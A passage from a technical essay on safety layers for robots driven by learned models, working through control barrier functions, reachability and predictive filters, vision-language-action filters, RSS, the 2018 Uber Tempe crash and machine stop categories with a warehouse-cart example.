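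However, the amount of trusted software grows quickly. Black-Box Simplex adds a simulator that must match the real robot. The Sant'Anna design adds a hypervisor, and on the rover also Linux and ROS 2. The researchers ran into unexpected behaviour in ROS 2, which they attributed to its intricate code, and needed several rounds of work to make messages between the two virtual machines reliable and fast. NVIDIA's evaluator has to judge traffic. These parts are still easier to check than a large driving model, but none is as simple as comparing two numbers, the simplicity that makes the argument attractive.

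The comparison also depends on a correct distance measurement. If dirt on the cart's scanner hides the worker, the module, though working as its engineers proved it would, leaves the learned model in control. The Sant'Anna researchers recommend a separate monitor for sensor faults but did not build one.

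## Checking and correcting each command before it reaches the motors

A Simplex layer takes control away from the learned model altogether. Another kind of safety layer leaves the model in control but checks each command and blocks or changes only the dangerous ones.

### Yes-or-no checks

The simplest version compares each command with a list of written limits, as Green's does, and either passes or blocks it. Suppose the warehouse cart receives 20 speed commands a second, and the list allows up to 1.5 metres a second in aisles 1 to 6. The worker stands 3 metres ahead. Each command to move at the maximum speed passes the check and moves the cart 7.5 centimetres, so the cart hits her on the fortieth command.

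An engineer could block any command that would bring the cart within half a metre of a person. The check then passes 33 commands and blocks the 34th, when the cart is 52.5 centimetres away. The cart needs exactly that distance to stop with the brakes assumed earlier, so it comes to rest just as it reaches the person. As with Simplex, checking only the next step triggers braking too late.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured what such checks miss on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. The robot had six registered skills, such as grasping, each with a description of the permissions it needed, its risk level and how to undo it. Before a skill started, the check could allow it, refuse it, ask a person or allow it with changes, such as less force near people. This check stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, as did two others modelled on earlier systems,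 AutoRT and RoboGuard. A simpler fixed list stopped 59.5%, because it missed violations that depended on context, such as entering a forbidden zone.

The two checks modelled on earlier systems stopped once a skill had started, so they detected none of the problems that arose later, such as excessive force or a person entering the workspace. A monitor that kept running detected 61.3% of these problems, but only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close. These figures are little evidence of how real detectors would perform, because the researchers set the detection probabilities themselves, at 60% on average. The researchers also prove that no command can reach the robot without passing the check, since their design has only one route to the motors. The model therefore can't bypass the rules, but the rules may still permit a dangerous command.

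### The nearest permitted command

A safety filter changes a proposed command as little as possible to keep the robot within a safe set of states. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a measure $h$ of the robot's safety margin. It is zero or more when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. To qualify, it must also leave the robot, in every safe state, at least one available command that satisfies

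$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. If the condition always holds, then

$$h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t},$$

which never falls below zero. The barrier certificate described earlier proves something similar about one backup controller. A control barrier function instead leaves the robot free to use any command that meets the condition.

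If the model proposes $u_{\text{model}}$, the filter sends the motors the command

$$u^*=\arg\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{model}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

A proposed command that already meets the condition passes unchanged. For many robots the condition is linear in the command, so correcting a command is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in a few milliseconds or less.

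For the cart, let $h=d-0.5$, where $d$ is the distance to the person in metres, and let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. If the worker stands still, the distance shrinks at the cart's speed $v$, so $dh/dt=-v$ and the condition becomes

$$v\le d-0.5$$

At 1.5 metres, the filter cuts a proposed speed of 1.4 metres per second to 1.0. At 0.8 metres, the speed limit is 0.3 metres per second. A cart that starts 1.5 metres away and moves at the limit is 0.87 metres away after one second and 0.55 metres away after three, and it never reaches half a metre.

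If the worker walks towards the cart at speed $w$, the limit becomes $v\le d-0.5-w$. The table gives it in metres a second.

| Distance | Worker standing still | Worker approaching at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1.0 |

A negative limit means that the cart must back away at least that fast. If it cannot reverse, or a pallet is in the way, no command is permitted. $h$ is then not a control barrier function, so the guarantee does not apply.

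### Reachability and predictive filters

Someone has to find a suitable $h$, which is hard for a complicated robot. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates one instead. It treats control as a game in which the robot responds as well as possible while the disturbance $w$, such as the worker's movement, does the most harm it can. The value $V(x)$ is the smallest safety margin that the robot will ever have if it starts in state $x$. A computer finds it by working backwards in small time steps. If $x'$ is the next state and $h$ the present margin,

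$$V(x)=\min\left\{h(x),\ \max_u\min_w V(x')\right\}$$

The robot is safe wherever $V$ is zero or more. If the worker stands still, the cart's best response is full braking at $b$ metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, that gives

$$V=d-0.5-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

With $b=3$, a cart moving at 1.5 metres a second is safe if the gap is at least 0.875 metres. If the worker may approach at up to 1.0 metre a second and the cart can reverse at that speed, the gap can initially close at 2.5 metres a second. It then shrinks by $2.5^2/6=1.04$ metres before it stops closing, so with the half metre added, the cart needs a gap of at least 1.54 metres to be safe.

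While the robot runs, it only needs to look up $V$. It can accept any command while $V$ is comfortably positive and use the calculated best response when $V$ nears zero. Building the table is difficult because its size grows rapidly with the number of variables. With 50 grid points for each variable, a cart and person described by two variables need 2,500 entries, while a description with six variables needs about 16 billion. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so it would need about $6\times10^{23}$ entries. Engineers therefore split such problems into smaller ones or train a neural network to approximate $V$, but a network's approximation needs its own proof.

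A *predictive safety filter* works out a whole plan at every step. It looks for the sequence of commands whose first command is closest to the model's:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_0-u_{\text{model}}\|^2$$

Every state in the plan must be safe, every command must be within the motors' limits, and the plan must end in a state where the robot can remain, such as standing still. The robot carries out only the first command, then plans again. If the computer finds no new plan in time, the robot follows the rest of the previous plan. Black-Box Simplex also checks a whole plan, but it can only accept or reject the learned controller's command, whereas a predictive filter can adjust it.

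Suppose the cart is 0.8 metres from the worker and may move 30 centimetres closer. Its brakes can reduce its speed by 0.3 metres a second every tenth of a second. If it moves at 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and then 0 metres a second, for a tenth of a second each, it covers exactly 30 centimetres. The predictive filter therefore permits 1.2 metres a second if the cart is already moving at about 1.2. This is four times the limit from the barrier function above, though a larger $\alpha$ would narrow the gap. The extra speed saves time, but the cart then depends on its brakes working at full strength.

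| Method | Needed beforehand | Calculated while the robot runs |
|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | A function $h$, and a proof that a permitted command always exists | The nearest permitted next command |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | A model of the robot, limits on disturbances, and a large computation | A value from a table |
| Predictive safety filter | A model of the robot, and a set of states where it can remain | A whole plan at every step |

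### Repairs for a real machine

*Model error.* On a slight slope, the cart might roll 0.1 metres a second faster than commanded. The simple filter would command it to stop 0.5 metres from the worker, but it would keep rolling until it was 0.4 metres away. There, the filter commands a reverse speed that cancels the error. Subtracting the largest possible error from the speed limit corrects this, giving $v\le d-0.5-0.1$, but requires a known bound on the error. An error in the measured distance needs a similar allowance.

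*Sampling intervals.* The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a real filter holds each command for a time $T$. If the cart drives at its limit, $v=\alpha h$, the margin at the next check is

$$h'=(1-\alpha T)\,h$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $T=0.1$ seconds, the cart uses up a tenth of the margin between checks, which is harmless. With $\alpha=15$, it would overshoot. Engineers therefore keep $\alpha T$ below 1 and allow for the distance that other things can move between checks. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, describe a filter for a robot arm that runs 20 times a second but updates the hazard's position only every fifth run, or every quarter of a second. The hazards in their main tests moved 1.25 centimetres in that time, but a worker walking at 1 metre a second would move 25 centimetres.

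*Actuator limits.* A cart that follows the limit $v=\alpha h$ has to slow down at a rate of $\alpha v$. At 1.5 metres a second with $\alpha=1$, that is 1.5 metres per second squared, which the brakes can manage. With $\alpha=3$ it is 4.5, which they can't. The repair is to include the braking distance in the margin, as reachability did, with $h=d-0.5-v^2/2b$. The filter then limits the cart's acceleration $a$ instead of its speed:

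$$a\le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right)$$

When the margin is zero, this requires full braking and no more, so a permitted command always exists if the worker stands still.

*Conflicting constraints.* Suppose the worker is 0.8 metres away and walking towards the cart, which must reverse at 0.7 metres a second. A pallet 0.6 metres behind it, with the same half-metre margin, limits reversing to 0.1 metres a second. Engineers can rank the rules by letting the cart exceed the pallet limit by $s$ and adding a large penalty $\rho s^2$ to the quantity the filter minimises. The filter then chooses $-0.7$ metres a second with $s=0.6$, so the cart risks bumping the pallet to avoid the worker. This ranking does not help if there are people on both sides. The filter then has to hand over to a backup controller, which may only be able to stop the cart.

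When no permitted command exists, Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter currently sends the model's original command to the arm and records the event, so the arm loses protection when it may need it most. The researchers acknowledge this and treat their collision figures as measurements, not as consequences of the proof. *VLPSA* (2026) points to crude obstacle shapes as another cause of the problem. An ellipsoid around a hollow object also covers the free space inside it, so the filter may rule out every command.

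### Filters around vision-language-action models

A barrier function needs distances, but a vision-language-action model receives only images and a written instruction. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEGIS, a system that estimates these distances. A vision-language model names the object in the scene most likely to be in the way. A second network finds that object in the image, and AEGIS uses depth measurements to represent it as an ellipsoid in space. The filter treats the robot's hand as another ellipsoid and uses the distance between the two as $h$. It takes about 0.4 milliseconds per command and doesn't require retraining the vision-language-action model.

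They tested it with the π0.5 model on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark they made by adding obstacles to 16 tabletop tasks. Each task has two obstacle placements with 50 random starts each, for a total of 1,600 episodes. Agarwal and Raghunathan later used the same model and benchmark but protected the wrist and forearm as well as the hand, and tracked hazards as they moved. They also tested their method on a small physical arm.

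| Test | Collisions, unfiltered | Collisions, filtered | Tasks completed, unfiltered | Tasks completed, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, still obstacles | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, still obstacles | 83.4% | 27.0% | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, mostly moving obstacles | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, physical arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

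The filters prevented more than half of the collisions in every test, with little overall loss in the number of tasks completed. AEGIS raised that number, apparently because an unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the object it was supposed to pick up. On the longest tasks, however, AEGIS reduced success from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observe that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training, such as unusually high above the table, where the model behaves erratically. Part of the improvement in safety also came from robots that did not finish their tasks. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with still obstacles, the robot avoided the hazard but failed the task in 1.5% of episodes without a filter, and in 21.9% with a version of the filter that protected the hand, wrist and forearm.

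In the simulated tests, a collision means that the robot moved an obstacle by more than a millimetre, directly or by pushing something else into it. In the physical tests, the researchers counted the episodes in which the arm touched the hazard. By this contact measure, the filter reduced the rate in Agarwal and Raghunathan's simulated moving-obstacle tests from 53.9% to 13.2%. Both studies measure collisions with one designated obstacle, whereas *WBAG* (2026) monitors every object that the robot does not need to touch and counts a completed task as unsafe if any of them moved too far.

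Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will not hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids completely enclose both, but about 31% of episodes still ended in a collision. AEGIS can make the obstacle's ellipsoid too small because it discards the 20% of measured points furthest from the obstacle's centre as likely errors. It also leaves the rest of the arm unprotected. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions that didn't involve these unprotected parts to the perception software, not the control calculation.

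Agarwal and Raghunathan's results suggest that better perception would solve only part of the problem. In one test with moving hazards, they replaced the camera-based estimates with each hazard's exact shape and motion. The collision rate fell only from 22.4% to 18.4%; without a filter, it was 46.0%. Several weaknesses of their filter could explain the remaining collisions. It leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected, estimates how the joints will move, and holds each command until the next step. It also lets dangerous commands through when it finds no permitted one. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) also takes obstacle positions straight from the simulator, to test control separately from perception.

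*VLPSA* notes that a filter has to protect whatever the robot is holding, since the held object can hit an obstacle when the hand does not. The same applies to mobile robots. If the cart's bin sticks out 20 centimetres in front of the bumper, a filter that keeps the bumper half a metre from the worker leaves only 30 centimetres between the worker and the bin.

In these systems the filter's arithmetic is deterministic, but learned networks decide which object it avoids. In six of 624 episodes, Agarwal and Raghunathan's vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected a different object. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) guides its filter with the policy's own *attention*, the weights that determine which parts of the image influence the network most. The policy already calculates these weights, but a filter that relies on them may miss an obstacle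 that the policy has overlooked. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) makes the filter itself a learned network that takes the safety rule as a sentence. These filters reduced collisions and were more reliable when given the obstacles' exact positions. When they used camera images, collision rates on two of the tasks remained high.

A collision rate of 27% would be unacceptable for the warehouse cart, but the cart's task is easier. An arm must touch some objects and avoid others, so it has to distinguish between them. The cart can stay away from anything its laser scanner detects, so it can avoid a worker without first identifying them.

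### The case for three layers

A filter that keeps the cart away from people does not check whether the cart should be in the aisle at all. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue in their May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, that no single check can cover every aspect of safety in a robot directed by a language model. They divide safety into three questions: whether the plan is what the user wanted and the rules permit it, whether the robot is in conditions that its makers have approved, and whether the motion itself is safe.

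Bensalem and colleagues propose a separate layer for each question because, they argue, the robot gets the information for each one at a different time. In the warehouse, the software can check that someone is allowed to order the bin before the cart uses its sensors. Only the sensors can show that a spill has closed the aisle, and the worker steps out only during the drive. Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. For example, the layer that prevents collisions can assume a speed limit that the layer above sets for a dark corridor.

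They prove that three is the minimum by showing what goes wrong when two layers merge.

- If the first two merge, the check has to judge the aisle before the sensors have seen it, or else delay the decision on permission until then.
- If the last two merge, the verdict on the aisle changes as the cart moves, so the motion controller has no fixed assumption to rely on.
- If the first and last merge, one program does two jobs at different times, so there is still a boundary between them inside the program.

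The third case shows a weakness in the proof. According to the proof, any design with fewer layers must either fail a requirement or "implicitly reconstruct" the three-layer structure. Suppose that one program on the cart checks the order when it arrives, the aisle before departure and the distance 20 times a second. This program meets every requirement, but it would count as three layers with hidden boundaries. No working program could then be a counterexample. The proof establishes that three kinds of check happen at different times, but not that a robot needs three separate components.

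The requirements are also open to question. The first requires the robot to decide whether an order is permitted before it observes the world, but the robot can't judge an order to throw away any empty boxes in aisle 3 until it has seen which boxes are empty. The second case assumes that the verdict on the aisle must stay fixed during the drive. A cart could instead recheck the aisle at every step and stop as soon as the aisle became unsafe. That might be harder to audit, but not necessarily less safe.

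Separate layers do have a practical advantage, because inspectors can test each one and engineers can replace one without examining the rest. Bensalem and colleagues also want to calculate the safety of the whole robot from its parts. If $U$, $O$ and $F$ mean that the user, operational and functional layers do their jobs, the chain rule of probability gives

$$P(\text{safe})=P(U)\,P(O\mid U)\,P(F\mid U,O)$$

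This is correct and does not require the layers to fail independently, but the paper's worked example contains errors. It sets the three layers' individual success rates at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which guarantees a safety of at least $0.95+0.90+0.92-2=0.77$. It then adds the probabilities that two layers fail together, 0.02 for each of the three pairs, and presents the result, 0.83, as a better lower bound. That sum omits the probability that all three fail at once, given as 0.004. Subtracting it gives the exact value of 0.826, so 0.83 is an upper bound.

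The chain rule should also give 0.826, but the paper's figures give $0.95\times0.94\times0.96=0.857$, so they cannot all describe the same robot. The pairwise failure rate implies that $P(O\mid U)$ is $0.87/0.95\approx0.916$, not 0.94. Even 0.857 would mean an unsafe outcome in about one run in seven. All of these numbers are illustrative, and the paper says that nobody yet has a sound way to estimate them for agents directed by language models. The mistakes don't affect the argument about timing, but because of them the example cannot support the paper's safety calculation.

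### The harness proposals

In language-model software, a *harness* is the program around a model that controls what the model sees, what it may do and when it runs. Robot makers currently write such safeguards by hand for each application. In *Harness Engineering for Physical AI*, Lee, Chae and Park (2026) propose that robot middleware such as ROS 2 should serve as the harness for learned models in robots. They argue that the middleware is the lowest layer that can influence a model's commands, computing time and network traffic together.

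The proposal has three parts. *Projection* checks, before the middleware publishes each output, whether the resulting motion would be stable, whether the processor has time for the output and whether the network can deliver it. *Isolation* reserves computing time and network capacity for the model and prevents it from using more. *Transfer* hands control to a verified baseline controller when an output fails the checks.

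ROS 2 can check changes to a setting against a range declared by the developer, but it does not check each speed command that a learned model publishes. It can also report a missed deadline, but it does not switch to another controller. For the cart, a harness could reject a command of 3 metres a second, stop a slow model from delaying the laser scanner's messages, and hand over to a braking program if the model's command came too late.

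The harness would enforce the declared limits without checking whether they were right. With a limit of 1.5 metres a second, it would pass every command in the first example, including the one that brings the cart into contact with the worker. The stability check would need something like a barrier function, and the braking program would need the proofs that Simplex requires. Lee, Chae and Park describe their contribution as an argument about where protection belongs, not as a finished system. They also exclude learned parts whose output a verified controller already limits. A cart whose model only picks the next step may not need a harness, but one whose model sets the wheel speeds directly probably would.

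Protection in the middleware is easy to reuse, but it makes a lot of code safety-critical, including ROS 2, which caused problems for the Sant'Anna researchers. Lee, Chae and Park note that lower layers can defeat a rule in the middleware, for example if a network card sends large messages ahead of small ones. A small filter next to the motors would reuse less existing software, but it could still catch a bad command that bypassed the middleware.

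In *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes*, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) extend the proposal to delivery robots and driverless cars. Their harness would change or reject any command outside a *safety envelope*, the range of conditions in which the robot can operate safely. But the envelope is learned. Engineers list known hazards, generate simulated scenes around them and train a model to estimate how close the robot is to danger. They say this approach can "guarantee safe urban mobility", but they report no test results, and a proof of concept is still under way. If the cart used such an envelope, its speed limit near the worker would depend on a network's estimate, and a deterministic filter would enforce that limit even when the estimate was wrong.

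## What a safety layer must sense, and the safe state it must reach

A backup controller or safety filter can protect the worker only if the robot can detect where she is and reach a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. Suppose the cart's stop rule works perfectly, but the sensors miss a person in one of every 10,000 encounters. In a warehouse with 1,000 encounters a day, the cart fails to react to someone every ten days on average. Many of those people will get out of the way, but the rule cannot protect the rest, and improving its code or timing would not make the sensors miss fewer people.

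### Detecting something and recognising someone

A certified safety laser scanner sweeps a beam through a flat plane, usually 10 to 20 centimetres above the floor. Engineers mark out a protective field in that plane, and if the scanner detects anything inside it, it switches off a signal that the motors need to run. Models for mobile robots typically detect anything at least 7 centimetres wide, about the width of a shin, even if it reflects less than 2% of the light. An internal fault or a dirty window also switches the signal off, so a cart with such a scanner would stop if dirt kept it from detecting the worker.

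The scanner detects that something is present but cannot distinguish a worker from a pallet or a loose sheet of plastic, so the cart stops for all three. It also measures only in its own plane, so it will miss a worker who leans out from a shelf at waist height.

A learned detector marks the people in a camera image. It can cover the whole body, work at longer range and ignore pallets, which the route planner handles. However, it misses some people and raises some false alarms, and its developers trade one error against the other when they set the score required to count something as a person. At ten images a second, a ten-hour day produces 360,000 images, so a false alarm in one image out of 10,000 would stop the cart 36 times a day. The developers can reduce these stops by raising the required score, but the detector then misses more people. They can also have the cart stop only after a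 person appears in three images in a row, which delays the stop by 0.2 seconds, or 30 centimetres of travel.

Checking several images in a row helps less than it would if misses were independent, because the cause of a miss, such as dark overalls against a dark shelf, usually lasts longer than one image. If a detector misses a person in 5% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in ten consecutive images is about one in ten trillion. But if one worker in 10,000 is dressed and lit so that the detector misses her in all ten, the failure rate is about one in 10,000.

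With a slow cart, engineers can leave the final stop to the laser scanner and use the learned detector only to slow down earlier. If the detector misses something, the cart brakes less smoothly, but the guarantee that it will stop in time still holds. This doesn't work at road speeds, because the protective fields of common safety scanners reach less than 10 metres. A car travelling at 72 kilometres an hour needs almost 29 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared and reacts instantly. Driverless cars therefore have to rely on software that interprets what their sensors detect.

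### A proof that assumes correct measurements

The best-known safety rule for driverless cars comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One part of it gives the distance that a car must keep from the car in front. The rear car moves at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$. The rear car speeds up at $a$ during its response time $\rho$, then brakes at only $b_{\min}$. The safe distance is

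$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

where the brackets with the plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the front car is standing still and the rear car does not speed up, this is the same as the cart's stopping-distance formula.

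Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second, with $\rho=0.5$ seconds, $a=2$, $b_{\min}=4$ and $b_{\max}=8$ metres per second squared. Then

$$d_{\min}=10+0.25+55.1-25\approx40\ \text{m}$$

The proof that this distance is enough follows the drive step by step. The rear car may start only if the gap is safe. If the gap later shrinks to $d_{\min}$, the car must respond as described, and $d_{\min}$ is exactly the distance needed for that response. The car keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and once stopped it may not start while the gap is unsafe. The rear car therefore cannot hit the car in front at any stage.

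*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of machines that combine software and continuous motion. The paper also turns the verified model into Python code in steps that preserve the proof.

Both proofs assume that the numbers in the formula are right. But the front car may brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, and the safe distance would then have been 45 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car can't determine this value. If engineers set it very high, the rear car must stay 65 metres back, as if every vehicle ahead could stop instantly. The researchers want regulators to choose reasonable values.

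A sensing error can have much worse effects. Suppose the front car has stopped, but the sensors measure its speed as 20 metres a second. The rule then allows a gap of 40 metres when 65 are needed, and in the worst case the rear car hits the front car at about 14 metres a second, or 51 kilometres an hour. If the sensors miss the front car altogether, the rule never applies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues design their driving policy assuming perfect sensing and deal with sensing errors separately.

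RSS also guarantees less than the claim about execution requires. It is designed to ensure that the car never causes an accident, but the car could still be in one. When a parked vehicle might hide a pedestrian, RSS lets the car assume that nobody will dart out unreasonably fast, because otherwise it could hardly drive through a city. A cart correctly following the same rule could still hit a worker who hurried out from between the shelves.

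### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car had radar, a laser scanner and cameras, and none reported a fault. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until it hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its software was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

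| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
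| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted each object's path from its past positions and the usual behaviour of its class. Whenever the classification changed, it ignored the past positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle and kept that class for a moment, it predicted that she would travel with the traffic in the next lane. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

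Uber had also programmed a one-second delay, called *action suppression*, to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The software held back the brakes for that second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. Meanwhile, it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The person in the driver's seat could also take over, but no alarm sounded to alert her. If braking within these limits could still avoid the collision after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

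The late recognition mattered more than the much-discussed delay. When action suppression began, the car was moving at 43 miles an hour (69 kilometres an hour) and was about 22 metres from the woman. If it had begun braking then, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at over 30 miles an hour, compared with the actual speed of about 39. The brakes could have stopped it in about 21 metres, but only if they had reached full force at once. When the radar first detected her, the car was 107 metres away, and it could have stopped in about 60 metres even with the one-second delay and the limits on braking.

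The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. The NTSB also faulted Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's oversight, and found that the pedestrian's unsafe crossing had contributed.

The car also had Volvo's standard emergency braking, a simpler safety system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided the collision in 17, because slowing the car gave her time to get across, and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

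The delay and the braking limits worked as designed but acted on false information, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. The delay also shows how sensing errors affect the rest of the execution layer, since engineers who cannot trust an alarm have a reason to delay braking. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed, allowed braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision, and left Volvo's system available.

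### More sensors, wider margins

The usual reply to sensing errors is to add sensors that fail in different ways. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three separate subsystems, each of which judges whether the situation is dangerous, with the majority deciding. Suppose that each one misses a danger with probability $p$, and that any two miss it together at most $c$ times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The car misses the danger only if at least two subsystems do. There are three possible pairs, so

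$$P(\text{miss})\le3cp^2$$

The same limit applies to false alarms, so the probability of either mistake is at most $6cp^2$. If each subsystem fails once in 100,000 hours and $c=1$, this limit is 0.6 failures per billion hours, below the paper's target of one per billion. Testing each subsystem for about 100,000 hours would then be enough, while testing the complete system would take more than a billion hours.

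The calculation depends on $c$. If the same fog defeats all three subsystems every time, $c$ is 100,000 and the car misses dangers as often as it would with one subsystem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the sensors have different weaknesses. Bad weather affects a camera but radar still works in it, and radar can react to irrelevant metal objects that don't affect a camera. Fog affects both cameras and laser scanners, but a camera tends to miss things in it, while a laser scanner tends to report things that aren't there. Their argument is plausible, but $c$ is very difficult to measure. Two independent subsystems of this quality would fail together once in 10 billion hours, and even ruling out a $c$ of 1,000 would take around 10 million hours of driving.

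Diverse sensors also need diverse software to process their data. Uber's car had all three kinds of sensor, but a single program combined their data and discarded the woman's past positions.

A majority vote may be the wrong choice for a warehouse. If only the radar detects the worker, the other two subsystems outvote it and the cart keeps going. A false alarm on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision, but in an aisle it usually delays the cart by only a few seconds. The cart can therefore stop whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle, which reduces misses but causes more needless stops. Under either rule, extra sensors lower the failure rate but do not restore the guarantee, because all of them could still miss her.

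*Margins set from measured error* can restore it for errors in distance, as they do for a safety filter, but only if the margin covers the largest possible error, which tests rarely establish. Suppose the engineers take 999 measurements and use the largest error as the margin. If conditions don't change, the next error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding that margin. The cart takes 1,000 readings in 100 seconds, so the margin will probably be too small now and then, although this is dangerous only when the cart has no room to spare.

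A distance margin also does nothing for a person who is missing from the data, since there is no reading to correct. Small position errors can matter too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a stopped car 150 metres ahead whose measured position is off by 5 metres, only about 3%. The error can place the stopped car on the roadside when it is actually in the lane, so the approaching car doesn't brake.

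A robot can keep its safety guarantee around areas its sensors don't cover by passing every gap slowly enough to stop, as long as people walk no faster than assumed and the sensors detect them once they appear. External cameras could reduce the delay.

### Nvidia's external cameras

Nvidia launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026 as a package of computer hardware, operating software and ready-made designs for robot safety. The details below are Nvidia's own account. In one design, the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, cameras around the worksite monitor the robots and the people, and AI software uses the footage to adjust the robots' behaviour. The main processor, IGX Thor, includes a *safety island*, a small separate computer with its own power supply and clock. Nvidia says the island is capable of safety integrity level 3, the second-highest of four grades in the standard IEC 61508. In one configuration,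 the AI software runs under Linux and the safety-critical functions run under a separate real-time operating system, an arrangement similar to the divided chip in the Sant'Anna experiments.

Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building Nvidia's Halos into its system for detecting people. *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Agility was the first company to adopt Halos, and that an Nvidia laboratory will help partners prepare for certification by outside bodies.

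A ceiling camera could help the cart by detecting the worker behind the shelves before she steps out. Whether it strengthens the guarantee depends on how the cart uses it. If the cart always passes gaps slowly and the camera can only slow it further, a missed detection leaves the worker no worse off than without the camera. If the cart speeds up when the camera shows an empty aisle, her safety depends on the camera, the network and the learned detector. NVIDIA advertises higher efficiency alongside workers, which suggests the second use. The cart would also travel 45 centimetres during a 0.3-second message delay, and it would have to slow down whenever messages stopped.

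NVIDIA lists more than 22,000 built-in safety mechanisms that detect hardware faults. Engineers call protection against such faults *functional safety*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish it from *nominal safety*, which concerns whether a car makes safe decisions when all its hardware and software work as intended. A processor can pass every internal check while the network running on it labels a worker as a shelf.

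### Three ways to stop a machine

Once the safety layer detects a danger, it must bring the robot to a safe state. For most factory machines, this means standing still. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | Power to the motors | Effect on the warehouse cart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Spring-loaded brakes clamp the wheels, and the bin may slide |
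| 1 | Kept on while the machine slows, then cut | The motors slow the cart smoothly, then the brakes hold it |
| 2 | Kept on during and after the stop | The motors hold the cart still |

Category 0 is attractive because it needs little to work. A relay opens and cuts power to the motors, so no software can keep them running. On the cart, springs apply the brakes and electricity holds them off, so the cart stops even if its battery dies.

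The same relay would make a walking robot fall. A stiff body with its weight 0.9 metres above its feet behaves like a pencil balanced on its tip. While the lean $\theta$ is small, it grows from its starting value $\theta_0$ as

$$\theta(t)=\theta_0\cosh\left(\frac{t}{0.3\ \text{s}}\right)$$

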